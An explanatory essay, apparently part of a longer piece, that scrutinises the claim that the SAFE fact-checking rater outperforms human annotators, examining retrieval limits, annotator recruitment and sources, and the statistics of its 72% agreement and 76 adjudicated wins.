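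*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) separates finding the evidence from judging it. The researchers gave the same model passages from a single retrieval, passages from a system that could request a second retrieval, and the correct evidence. On 63 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, accuracy was 38.1% with one retrieval, 47.6% with the optional second and 87.3% with the correct evidence. On 55 claims from ClimateCheck, the figures were 60.0%, 56.4% and 70.9%. The samples are small, and the drop from 60.0% to 56.4% is only two claims. The single retrieval also ranked passages by the words they shared with the claim, a much cruder method than a Google search. Still, the wide gap on AVeriTeC suggests that a rater with a good model can fail mainly because it didn't find the right page.

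### The verdict

In the last step, the model reads the fact alongside all the snippets and labels it supported or not supported. The "not supported" label covers both facts that the snippets contradict and facts that the snippets neither support nor contradict. In the human part of the *VERISCORE* study, annotators judged 320 claims from various kinds of model output against Google results, and these two groups were very different in size.

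| Annotators' finding | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The results support the claim | 176 | 55% |
| The results contradict the claim | 9 | 2.8% |
| The results don't settle some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| The results conflict with one another | 7 | 2.2% |

If the last three rows all count as "not supported", 144 claims fail, and the search found clear evidence against only nine of them. The proportion for SAFE may be different, because these annotators saw the results of one query per claim, and five queries might find more. Many of the claims also came from explanations and conversations, which are harder to check than biographies.

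Reading the full web pages instead of the snippets would not have helped much. The researchers opened the pages behind the search results for 15 of the unresolved claims. This settled one, because a notice at the bottom of a page confirmed that Google maintains the software framework Angular. Two claims were too vague to check. One was that archaeologists had unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon", which sounds invented but contains nothing specific to refute. The researchers ran further searches on the other 12 and found weak evidence against one and nothing on the rest.

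A model may be right to leave some of these claims unsupported, and a developer who wants to discourage unfounded detail may be happy to penalise them. But then 90% precision doesn't mean 10% of the statements are false.

The model can also misjudge evidence that is good enough. Xie and colleagues examined 135 errors made by their own rater. In 30 cases the outside evidence was missing, incomplete or wrong, and in another 16 the model relied on something it remembered incorrectly. Poor reasoning caused 26 errors, eight of them because the model was too literal. For instance, it rejected a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence called it the "Word-Cross Puzzle". In 11 cases the reference label, rather than the rater, was probably wrong, and 33 items were either not claims at all or too unclear or subjective to judge.

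### What the snippets don't reveal

SAFE doesn't check where a snippet came from. If three websites copy a wrong date from one another, the model may treat the three matching snippets as independent confirmation. Many pages could repeat the questionable claim that Gerhard Fischer invented the metal detector in the same way. Xie and colleagues stop searching when results repeat, which saves money but doesn't help the model work out which page was the original.

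Pages written by language models are another risk. Suppose a website publishes a chatbot's biography of Ada Lindqvist, the botanist invented for the earlier example, and it says she won a royal medal. If another chatbot makes the same mistake, the rater can find that page in a search and mark the claim as supported. Using an old copy of Wikipedia partly protects against this. Huang and Chen used one from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, but a rater that relies on it can't check anything more recent.

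The wording of a query can make matters worse, because a search for a false claim may favour pages that repeat it. To guard against this, Badshah and colleagues base their first query on the question alone, without assuming that the answer is correct. SAFE starts from the fact it is checking, although a query such as "who directed The Devil's Advocate" is just as neutral.

SAFE has no label for claims on which sources disagree, so its model has to choose between supported and not supported. *VERISCORE* counts a claim as supported only if no search result contradicts any part of it, so one mistaken page among ten can cause a correct claim to be rejected. Xie and colleagues found an error caused by a page that put the number of mammal species in the Amazon at more than 430, when the correct figure was 427. They attribute another 15 of their 135 errors to questions that are open to debate, such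 as whether Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco. Bang and colleagues say more generally that the outside authority a factuality test needs can be hard to define and even controversial.

Conflicting results affected only 2.2% of the claims in the *VERISCORE* study, but those conflicts arose by chance. A direct test would place pages known to be false among the search results and count how many verdicts changed. Without such a test, the 2.2% figure is a poor guide to subjects where people are spreading false information, or to little-known people with only one or two pages about them.

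Ordinary changes in search results seem to matter less. *PASS-FC* repeated its main experiment after two months, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, though individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

### Three redesigns

VeriScore, FIRE and BAFE each change a different part of the pipeline. BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) is the two-stage rater that Zhao and colleagues built for their study of answer length.

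| Step | SAFE | VeriScore | FIRE | BAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Every statement | Verifiable claims only | None (starts from ready-made claims) | Every statement |
| Rewrite | Every fact | As part of the split | None | Only facts that fail the Wikipedia check |
| Check relevance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search | Five queries, top three snippets each | The claim itself as the query, up to ten results | Only if the model is unsure, up to a limit | One Wikipedia page, then one query with five results if needed |
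| Verdict | After all the searches | After the search | As soon as the model is confident | After each stage |

**VeriScore** changes the beginning of the process. Its splitter receives the question, up to three sentences before the current sentence and one after it, so it can replace "the film" with a title straight away. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, and extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, including details such as time and place. It found 2.1 claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in its creative stories. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, uses the same definition of a verifiable claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore's pipeline, with GPT-5 as the model.

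The size of each claim affects the score. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so if the year were wrong, the whole claim would fail and precision would be 0%. A method that split the sentence into three facts would reject only the fact with the wrong year, giving a precision of 67%. Scores from VeriScore and SAFE are therefore not directly comparable. Longer claims are also harder to match to a snippet. VeriScore's claims from explanatory answers averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's facts from biographies.

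**FIRE** changes the middle steps of this process by letting the model decide at each turn, based on its confidence, whether to give a final answer or write another query. It can therefore answer without searching at all. For example, a capable model might well remember who directed *The Devil's Advocate* and run no search. In a test on one set of claims, GPT-4o-mini rated most of them without searching when it could reason step by step. Xie and colleagues report accuracy close to SAFE's with far fewer searches. When GPT-4o was not allowed to search, it became worse at spotting false claims in one of three test sets and slightly better in the other two.

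That result suggests that the test claims were mostly common knowledge, which the researchers acknowledge. Their selection of claims may also have favoured FIRE. For two of the four datasets, they left out every claim that annotators had labelled "not supported" and kept only those labelled supported, partly supported or refuted. That part of the test therefore had few cases of missing evidence, which was the most common reason for a claim to fail in the *VERISCORE* study. FIRE also does not always check claims against a knowledge source. When it answers from memory, its label depends on what the model learned in training, so a rater that learned the same error as the model it is grading will pass that error.

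Unlike SAFE, **BAFE** checks each fact against Wikipedia first. If the fact fails there, the model rewrites it and runs one Google search, reading the titles and snippets but not the "Missing" notices. The Hackford fact would normally fail against Flaherty's Wikipedia page and pass after the Google search. In a check against human labels by Zhao and colleagues, BAFE scored about five percentage points higher than SAFE.

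This order fits the Gasalla case well, because a full article contains what the snippets left out. But it gives every fact two chances to pass, and a fact that passes the first check doesn't get a second, so a fact that repeats an error in Wikipedia is accepted. BAFE also makes its first comparison before rewriting the fact, which at that point still says only "the film". If Flaherty's page mentioned a different film by Hackford, the model could accept the fact for the wrong reason.

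## Who the human annotators were and what they were asked

Min and colleagues collected the human labels in the comparison to measure the accuracy of three language models. They finished around April 2023, and Wei and colleagues reused the labels about a year later to evaluate SAFE. The published numbers are consistent with this reuse. The averages that Min and colleagues report work out to roughly 505 biographies and 17,000 facts, close to the 16,011 facts that SAFE rated. Min and colleagues also spent $4 on each biography, the same amount that press reports gave as the human cost of an answer.

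The original purpose matters because an average over thousands of facts can be accurate even when many single labels are wrong, provided the mistakes in the two directions roughly balance. In Min and colleagues' tests of automatic raters, ChatGPT judged single facts better than a combination built on a smaller model. But most of its mistakes were passing facts that should have failed, so its overall score was further from the human one for two of the three models being rated. Wei and colleagues used the human labels one at a time, so mistakes couldn't balance out. Each wrong human label produces a disagreement that isn't due to an error by SAFE or, if SAFE made the same mistake, an agreement that isn't evidence of its accuracy.

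Lage and Ostermann (2025) also used the labels as a fixed reference. In *OpenFActScore*, they rebuilt the automatic version of FActScore with open models and judged each model by how far its scores fell from the human ones. They call the difference an error rate, which assumes the annotators were right.

### How the labels came about

To include obscure people as well as famous ones, Min and colleagues sorted people into 20 categories, by five levels of prominence and four regions, and drew evenly from each. They measured prominence by how often a person was mentioned in Wikipedia or how many views their page had, whichever was larger. About two fifths of the 183 people should therefore come from the two lowest levels, where both counts were under 1,000. The models scored lower on these people, with ChatGPT's FActScore falling from about 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the least.

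Each of the three models then wrote a biography of each person, unless it declined, as ChatGPT did for about one person in seven. One group of annotators corrected the division of the biographies into facts, and a second group then labelled the facts. The second group marked a fact irrelevant without checking it if it clearly didn't belong in the biography, and looked up the rest in Wikipedia. They also edited the text, because Min and colleagues wanted human corrections for an experiment on automatic editing.

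One labeller normally handled all three biographies of a person together, which saved time because much of the reading was the same. In 10% of these tasks, a second labeller also checked the biographies. The two agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's, or about 91% overall. The other 90% of tasks had only one labeller, so most of the human labels in the SAFE comparison are one person's judgment.

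### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticises inflated claims about AI, made the best-known criticism of the claim within days. VentureBeat reported that he suggested on Twitter that "superhuman" here meant "better than an underpaid crowd worker, rather a true human fact checker". He compared this to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. Chess programs of that period could beat most amateurs, but no program won a match against the reigning world champion until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

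VentureBeat considered this a valid point and asked for details of the annotators' qualifications, pay and working methods. The news site ForkLog reproduced a fuller text of the post, which is more tentative than the short quotation. Marcus began by admitting that he couldn't find out much about the human subjects on a quick read, and he phrased the remark about crowd workers as a question.

An appendix to the FActScore paper had already described much of who the annotators were and what they were asked. Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients choose people by their profiles, and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. For labelling, they hired only freelancers who listed fact-checking as an area of expertise. Every worker also had to take a two-hour qualification test.

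"Crowd worker" usually means a person who picks up small standard tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, often for very little money. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the human baselines behind earlier claims that language systems had overtaken people. The baseline for a reading test called ReCoRD came from 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Workers on two versions of SQuAD, a widely used set of reading questions, earned $9 and $10.50. The better-paid baselines they describe belong to SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. The table compares two of these baselines with the FActScore labels and the ones that Zhao and colleagues later collected to check their own rater.

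| Source of the human labels | Hourly pay | Screening or training | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, one task (does one sentence follow from another?) | $17 | At least 65% correct on 20 practice items | 5, majority vote |
| SuperGLUE, six other tasks | $23.75 | Practice score at or above the median | 5, majority vote |
| FActScore | $15 to $25 | Fact-checking listed as expertise, two-hour test | 1, or 2 for a tenth of the tasks |
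| Zhao and colleagues | $15 | 40 minutes of training, then 50 practice labels that the researchers reviewed | 3, majority vote |

The FActScore labellers were screened and not badly paid by the standards of the field, so "underpaid crowd worker" describes them poorly. Min and colleagues chose their labellers more carefully than most, but they had fewer people check each item, as the last column of the table shows. The other studies used three or five people per item, so one person's mistake seldom decided the label.

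The second half of Marcus's remark is better supported. The freelancers reported their own expertise on their profiles. Min and colleagues call them highly qualified, but their account of the recruitment doesn't include the pass mark for the test or the number of people who took part. Even a very good freelancer had fewer resources than a magazine fact-checker, who can telephone the subject, ask for documents and spend an afternoon on one doubtful sentence. The FActScore labellers had an encyclopedia and, as their pay implies, not much time. If "superhuman" means better than the best people can do under good conditions, these labels can't support the claim, however skilled the labellers were.

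It is not clear whether Wei and colleagues kept the word "superhuman" in the version later published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The press reports that quote it are about the March 2024 version.

### Seconds per fact

Min and colleagues don't say how long the labelling took, but the pay gives a good idea. The $4 for a biography covers 9.6 minutes of work at $25 an hour, or 16 minutes at $15 an hour. Dividing these times by the average number of facts in a biography gives the time per fact, assuming every biography cost the same.

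| Model that wrote the biography | Facts per biography | Time per fact at $25 an hour | Time per fact at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 22 seconds | 37 seconds |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 17 seconds | 28 seconds |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 14 seconds | 24 seconds |

These figures are rough. They may overstate the time available for checking, since the labellers also had to edit the text, and the $4 may also cover the earlier work of correcting the split. But irrelevant facts needed no checking, which left more time for the rest. Grouping the biographies also saved time, because a labeller with all three biographies of one person had to read the person's article only once, and many of the facts would have repeated one another. That labeller had between 29 and 48 minutes for about 100 facts.

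Twenty seconds is plenty of time to check many facts. One biography said the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but a sentence in Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. A labeller who has the article open can settle that almost at once. Confirming that something is missing takes much longer. PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. To reject this confidently, a labeller has to read her whole page to check that the film isn't mentioned, and ideally look for her on the film's page too. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, seven were of this kind and ten were simple contradictions like Teixeira's date.

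The labellers that Zhao and colleagues hired probably had more time. Three university students took about ten hours to label 786 facts from biographies, or about 46 seconds a fact if each of them spent ten hours. They also had more sources, because they could use the whole internet.

Labellers spent the most time per fact on InstructGPT's biographies and the least on PerplexityAI's, and their agreement with each other followed the same order across the three models. Three is too few to show that haste lowered agreement. PerplexityAI's biographies were also harder to label. It copied subjective passages from web pages, and its errors tended to be subtle because it had searched before it wrote.

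### Where two labellers differed

Min and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause and found that only 21% were due to a mistake by one of the labellers. In about 70%, the answer was debatable. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He was famous as an actor, but he did produce one music video. It also wrote that the cricketer Jack Leach "has since become a member of the England Test team", and Wikipedia confirms that he is a member but doesn't make clear since when. Another biography credited an architect with the first building in Edmonton to have a LEED certificate, an award for environmentally sound design. According to Wikipedia, the building was the first in the city to reach LEED Gold, a particular grade of the award, so whether a labeller accepted the claim would depend on how strict they were.

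Zhao and colleagues found much the same in the later study when they reviewed 50 facts on which their students had differed, and they put 24% of the cases down to error. One of the disagreements they did not put down to error was over the statement that the pharaoh Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. Some students accepted it because sources describe him defending the country against outside threats, while others thought defending a country was different from making it stable. They disagreed even though they had been instructed that a source need only strongly imply a fact, not state it outright. All three students agreed on 685 of the 786 facts, or 87%.

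Open-ended cases like these may have no correct label. Declerck and colleagues argue that evaluations generally go wrong by assuming that every item has a single true answer, when people can disagree because a question is subjective or underspecified as well as because they were careless. Some of SAFE's disagreements with the labellers were therefore probably like the labellers' disagreements with each other.

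If labellers disagree on 12% of PerplexityAI's facts and a fifth of those disagreements are plain mistakes, one of the two labellers was wrong on about 2.5% of the facts. This small share leaves out mistakes that both labellers made. If both make the same mistake, for example because they both stop at the end of the subject's own page, the fact is counted in the 88% on which they agree.

### Wikipedia for the people, the web for SAFE

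That habit can lead to wrong labels. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. A labeller marked this as not supported, presumably after reading the article about Arbore, which doesn't mention it. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper lists him among the staff.

Min and colleagues found this case when they reviewed 30 facts labelled unsupported. They judged three of the labels, or 10%, to be annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the subject's own page. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The sample also covers only one kind of label from one model. Labellers rejected about 12% of PerplexityAI's facts, so if a tenth of those rejections were wrong, the errors would affect just over 1% of all its facts. The review didn't check for the opposite error,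 in which a labeller passes a fact that Wikipedia doesn't support.

The rate could well differ for the other models. InstructGPT didn't search, and labellers rejected 43% of its facts. Many of these must have been inventions with no evidence on any page. PerplexityAI worked from web pages, so a claim it made that was missing from one article was more likely than one of InstructGPT's to be true and to appear in another.

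Whether the Arbore label was a mistake depends on the rule the labeller was following. Zhao and colleagues say that the FActScore labellers could use only preset Wikipedia pages. If that meant the subject's own page, the label was correct, because his page has no evidence for the claim. But Min and colleagues name the English Wikipedia as the source and count the label as an error, which makes sense only if the labeller should have looked at other articles. In a disagreement over Jack Leach, one labeller missed that he bats left-handed, a detail in the squad table of the page on the England cricket team, and they count this as a mistake too. The written standard seems to have been all of English Wikipedia, but the labellers sometimes applied a narrower one.

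SAFE could search the web, so it had a much wider source than either. The table lists three facts that labellers or reviewers found unsupported, and the result one might expect from a web search for each. The last column applies if SAFE labelled the fact as supported.

| Fact | Where the evidence is | Who would be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. | Wikipedia, but not on his own page | The labeller, by the rules of the study |
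| Hibo Wardere published a memoir. | Google Books, but not Wikipedia | Nobody, since the labeller had to use Wikipedia |
| The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. | A Wikipedia passage says so, but a table lists one award, and the news article that the passage cites doesn't support it | SAFE, for trusting the passage |

In the first case, a more careful labeller would have helped. In the second, even an expert fact-checker would have had to give the same label, because the question was whether Wikipedia supports the claim. Marcus objects to who the annotators were, but what they were asked is a bigger problem for the comparison, because they and SAFE were following different rules.

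A web search can usually reach Wikipedia as well as other sites, so it is more likely to find support that Wikipedia lacks than to miss support that Wikipedia contains. It does sometimes miss such support. For example, the search extracts for the actor Antonio Gasalla left out the stage career described on his Wikipedia page. SAFE's searches could also draw on about another year of information added to the web. These differences affect how many of the 76 disagreements that SAFE won are real wins.

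It is harder to say how often the sources differed in practice. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 rejected facts, found support for only three, and concluded that Wikipedia contained most of the important information available elsewhere. But those facts came from biographies written by ChatGPT. The web would probably support more of PerplexityAI's rejected facts, because PerplexityAI took its material from the web.

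### What a fair comparison needs

Declerck and colleagues published their criticism ten months before SAFE appeared, and much of it applies here, though it concerns other tests. They point out that the builders of Deep Blue took on the strongest player in the world, while language researchers often treat the "human baseline" as a known level without asking which people set it. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people and systems answered different sets of questions. On one task, people saw only 3% of the test, while the systems saw all of it. The SAFE comparison avoids that fault because the program and the people labelled the same facts, but they could not consult the same evidence.

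Declerck and colleagues recommend that researchers train annotators well and pay them enough to care about the result. Researchers should also report how many annotators took part, how they were recruited, their background and expertise, their hourly pay, the guidelines they followed and how many of them labelled each item. Min and colleagues did better on these points than most of the studies that Declerck and colleagues examined. Another recommendation is to publish each annotator's labels separately, so that others can compare a program with the best annotator as well as the average. That comparison is impossible for nine tenths of the FActScore tasks, which had only one annotator each.

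*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard, sets out what AI developers should disclose about tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. A developer that compares a model with people should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should also describe the resources they had during the test and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer that leaves out human participants has to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical. The standard concerns a different kind of test, but a summary of the SAFE result that followed its rule on differences would have to say that the people used Wikipedia and the program used Google.

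A fair test of a rater like SAFE would give people the same facts, the same question and access to the same web. Several people would label each fact independently, with enough time to follow a claim from one page to another. They would record the page that decided their label so that a third party could check it. Declerck and colleagues recommend asking annotators for their reasons, partly because people who must give reasons pay more attention. The reasons would also help separate real errors from differences in sources. For example, if a labeller rejected a fact and cited the article on Arbore, a reader could see where the search stopped.

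The students who worked for Zhao and colleagues came close to these conditions. Three of them checked each fact, using the open web, and they had to supply a link if they found the support beyond Wikipedia or the top search results. But the study treated the majority vote as the truth, so it could measure how often a program agreed with people but not whether it was more accurate than they were. To test that, researchers need a third judgment that is independent of both and more reliable than either.

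A faulty comparison doesn't show that people are better, either. Declerck and colleagues reviewed language tests and write that, without results from a properly designed one, nobody can claim that humans still outperform the systems. Similarly, we don't know whether Marcus's true fact-checker would have beaten SAFE on these biographies, because no such fact-checker labeled them.

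## What 72% agreement and 76 wins in 100 disagreements show

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with the annotators' on all 16,011 facts and found that the labels matched on 72%, or about 11,500. They then judged 100 of the nearly 4,500 disagreements themselves and took the result as a guide to the rest.

### Why agreement alone could not settle it

Some step of this kind was needed because the agreement rate alone doesn't establish SAFE's accuracy. SAFE's accuracy would have been exactly 72% if the annotators had been right about every fact, but if they made mistakes, it could have been higher or lower, depending on who was right when the two sides differed. The table shows how widely SAFE's accuracy could vary at 72% agreement.

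| Annotators' true accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy for SAFE | Highest possible accuracy for SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% | 82% |
| 80% | 52% | 92% |
| 72% | 44% | 100% |

In the second row, the labels that the annotators share with SAFE can supply at most 72 of the annotators' 90 points, so at least 18 points come from disagreements that the annotators won. Disagreements make up 28 points in all, which leaves at most 10 for SAFE to win, so its total is at most 82.

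In the last row, SAFE could be right every time, with every disagreement an annotator's mistake, and a researcher who measured only agreement would still score it at 72%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) make the same objection to scoring a model against human labels in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, because such a score can show that the model matches people but not that it does better. Wei and colleagues were therefore right to examine the disagreements.

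By the same reasoning, SAFE can be more accurate than the annotators only if the annotators were wrong on more than 14% of the facts, half of the 28% on which the two disagreed.

### From 76 wins to a lead of 15 points

SAFE won 76 of the 100 adjudicated cases. Suppose that this share holds for all the disagreements, and that every label the two sides shared was right. Then:

**SAFE's accuracy = 72 + 0.76 × 28 = 93.3%**

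**annotators' accuracy = 72 + 0.24 × 28 = 78.7% at most**

The second figure is a maximum because it assumes the annotators won 24 cases, when they won only 19. In the other five, both labels were presumably wrong, which is possible because there are three labels. With 19 wins, the annotators' accuracy is 77.3%. The calculations below count all five as wins for the annotators.

Not every shared label will have been right, of course. If a tenth of them were wrong, both sides would lose 7.2 points, leaving SAFE at 86.1% and the annotators at 71.5%. SAFE's lead would still be 14.6 points, because it depends only on the disagreements:

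**lead = share of facts in dispute × (share SAFE won − share the annotators won)**

**= 28 × (0.76 − 0.24) = 14.6 points**

So 93.3% is a ceiling on SAFE's accuracy, and nothing in the published figures indicates how far below it the true value lies.

A hundred cases is also a small sample. The 95% interval for 76 wins in 100 is about 67% to 83% (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions), which puts the lead between about 9 and 19 points. The 72% adds almost no uncertainty because it comes from 16,011 facts. The interval assumes the cases were drawn at random and accounts only for chance in that draw, not for mistakes in judging the cases.

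### Who judged the 100 cases

Wei and colleagues judged the cases themselves and treated their own labels as correct. They could use the whole internet, so their source was much the same as SAFE's and wider than the annotators'. It is unclear whether they could see which label was SAFE's.

It matters whether the judges knew which answer was SAFE's, because so many of these cases are debatable. When two FActScore labellers disagreed, the answer was open to argument about 70% of the time. For example, people could disagree about whether producing one music video makes Chadwick Boseman a producer. Judges who have spent months building SAFE, and who know it said yes, may well decide in good faith that one video is enough. If 52 of the 100 cases were this debatable, and the judges gave them all to SAFE where neutral judges would have split them evenly, the bias would account for SAFE's entire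 lead.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when two tests give conflicting results. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study of a rapid chlamydia test in Fiji, reports that samples with conflicting results were retested with the initial results masked. The case for masking is stronger when people rate facts, because a question about who counts as a producer leaves more room for bias than a laboratory assay does.

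### How many wins would have to change

A win for SAFE could be undeserved because the annotators were right and SAFE was wrong, in which case the win should go to them. It could also be undeserved because both were right according to the sources they used, as with Hibo Wardere's memoir, which appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. Such a case doesn't show that either rater is better, so it is fair to set it aside. The table shows SAFE's lead, in percentage points, after correcting different numbers of its 76 wins.

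| Wins corrected | Lead if they go to the annotators | Lead if they are set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| 26 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 40 | −7.8 | 3.4 |
| 52 | −14.6 | 0 |

SAFE and the annotators would tie if 26 of SAFE's 76 wins should have gone to the annotators, or if 52 should be excluded. Moving only 17 wins to the annotators, or excluding 37, would bring a tie within the 95% interval, so SAFE's lead would no longer be statistically clear.

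Some of SAFE's wins might be undeserved because the judges, like SAFE, relied on the web. A person checking a claim on Google will often type much the same query as SAFE and read the same pages. When a page is wrong, as with Wikipedia's passage on the awards for the film *Kick*, it misleads both. An annotator who followed the passage's citation would reject a claim based on it, but SAFE would probably accept the claim, and a judge who stopped at the passage would give SAFE the win.

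This can't easily explain the whole lead. Suppose the two sides had really been right in 50 cases each. For SAFE to win 76, the judges would have had to recognise all 50 of its correct labels and be misled in 26 of the other 50. It seems unlikely that more than half of SAFE's errors came from pages that would also fool a person, since many of its known errors come from misreading a snippet. For example, a person who opened the page about *City of God* would see that the film's 50 nominations were not all for Academy Awards.

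The difference in sources is harder to dismiss. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE agreed with the majority label of students, who could search the whole web, on 84.5% of 786 facts. The automatic version of FActScore, which looks at one Wikipedia page, agreed on only 70.0%, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure mainly to the narrowness of that source. In the 2024 comparison, the people were limited to Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web, and the agreement rate was 72%. A gap between sources could therefore produce disagreement on the scale that Wei and colleagues found.

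The parallel is loose. The two studies used different biographies, and FActScore also loses agreement by failing to fill in missing names.

### Could the annotators have been wrong so often?

If SAFE was right in the 76% of disagreements it won, the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all the facts (0.76 × 28%). This figure is surprising given what else is known about their labels, at least if the errors came from carelessness.

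Where two people labelled the same facts, they agreed on about 91% of them. If each was wrong on about 21%, their error rates add up to nearly 43 points. Facts that only one of them got wrong account for at most 9 of those points, because the two disagreed on those facts. The other 34 points or so must come from facts that both got wrong. Each of these facts counts twice in the total, so they make up about 17% of all facts. Roughly four fifths of each person's mistakes would then be on facts that the other also got wrong.

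Two labellers rarely make the same slip of attention, but shared habits and rules can lead them to the same label. Both may stop at the subject's own page, follow the instruction to use Wikipedia, or take the same view of what is relevant. So if the 76 wins are sound, most of them probably reflect a systematic difference between how the annotators worked and the standard the judges applied.

It is less clear which difference mattered most. Facts that the web supports and Wikipedia doesn't could account for some of SAFE's wins, because the judges could use the whole internet. Min and colleagues found web support for only three of the 30 rejected facts they checked. The labellers rejected roughly a quarter of all facts, so at that rate the wrongly rejected facts would make up 2% or 3% of the total, or about 9 in every 100 disagreements. With a sample of 30, the true rate could be nearly three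 times as high, or about 25 in every 100 disagreements. Setting aside 9 wins leaves SAFE 12 points ahead, and setting aside 25 leaves it almost 8 points ahead. These estimates are rough because the 30 facts came from only one model's biographies.

Many wins are still unexplained. Some may be facts that the annotators wrongly marked as supported, an error that Min and colleagues did not look for. Others may come from disagreements about relevance. The labellers marked about one in six of PerplexityAI's facts irrelevant without checking them. If SAFE looked up the same facts and found support, the two sides disagreed about what belongs in a biography rather than about what is true. It is unclear how Wei and colleagues treated those labels. Breaking down the 76 wins by the label each side gave would resolve much of this uncertainty.

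### What medicine learned from rechecking only the conflicts

Medical researchers have long used this method, which they call discrepant analysis, and its original purpose was much like that of Wei and colleagues. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) describe when it is used in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. A new test for an infection may detect cases that the established test misses, and these look like false alarms when judged against the established test. Researchers therefore run a further test on the samples that were positive only on the new test, and reclassify the confirmed ones as infected.

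Nobody rechecks the samples on which the tests agree, so mistakes the tests share are counted as correct. In a hypothetical case, two raters label 1,000 facts as supported or not supported. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 640 facts and both wrong on 40. They disagree on the other 320, and each is right on 160 of those. If a perfect judge checks only the disagreements and every agreed label is counted as correct, each rater is credited with 640 + 40 + 160 = 840 correct labels. The judge correctly finds the raters equal, but both appear to be 84% accurate, which is 4 points too high.

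Rechecking only one kind of conflict, as in the procedure Green and colleagues describe, does more harm. Each recheck can raise the new test's measured performance but never lower it, because the samples that it alone called negative are not rechecked. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) finds that the method usually overstates a test's performance, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of all three tests. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorses another researcher's conclusion that the bias is inherent. Critics also object in principle that the new test's results help determine which samples are rechecked, and so influence the standard by which researchers then judge the test.

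Applied to the 2024 comparison, these criticisms affect some figures and not others.

| Figure | Effect of rechecking only the disagreements |
|---|---|
| 72% agreement | None, because it comes before any recheck |
| SAFE's accuracy of 93.3% | Too high, by the share of facts that both sides got wrong |
| Annotators' accuracy of 78.7% | Too high by the same amount |
| SAFE's lead of 14.6 points | None, provided the sample was random and the judges were reliable and favoured neither side |

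The lead is therefore the most defensible result in the study. But the proviso in the last row is hard to meet, and medical researchers have sometimes declined to draw a conclusion when they could not meet it. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new system for detecting respiratory infections and an established one gave conflicting results in 86 cases. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of them, or 64%. The researchers wrote that this did not establish which result was correct, because they had applied the third test only to the conflicts and because it was also a molecular panel with its own limits, and they did not reclassify any results. A judge who searches the web to check SAFE, which also searches the web, is in a similar position to that third test, although SAFE's 76% is a larger majority.

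In the same study, the new system's win rate depended on which system had found an infection. Among newly collected samples, the third test agreed with the new system in 26 of the 35 cases where only the established system had found an infection, but in only 16 of the 33 where only the new system had found one. An overall win rate would have hidden this difference. SAFE might likewise have been much better at catching false claims that the annotators passed than at finding support for claims they rejected, or the reverse.

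*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports such results differently. It describes what further tests of the conflicting results found, but does not revise the main performance figures to reflect them. Using this approach, Wei and colleagues would have presented 72% agreement as the main result and the 76 wins as a reason to suspect the labels, with a full comparison still to be done.

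### Agreement, chance and truth

The 72% needs some care too, because two raters will often agree by luck. If each labels half of the facts supported at random, they will agree on 50%. If each labels 80% supported, still at random, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 72% would then be barely better than guessing. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

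**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement of 72% gives a kappa of 0.44 when the labels split evenly, but only 0.13 when 80% of them are "supported". Roughly 60% of the FActScore labels were "supported". If SAFE's share was similar, and the other two labels are merged into one, chance agreement is 52% and kappa is about 0.42. That is well above chance but much weaker than 72% suggests. Keeping the three labels separate would lower chance agreement and raise kappa somewhat.

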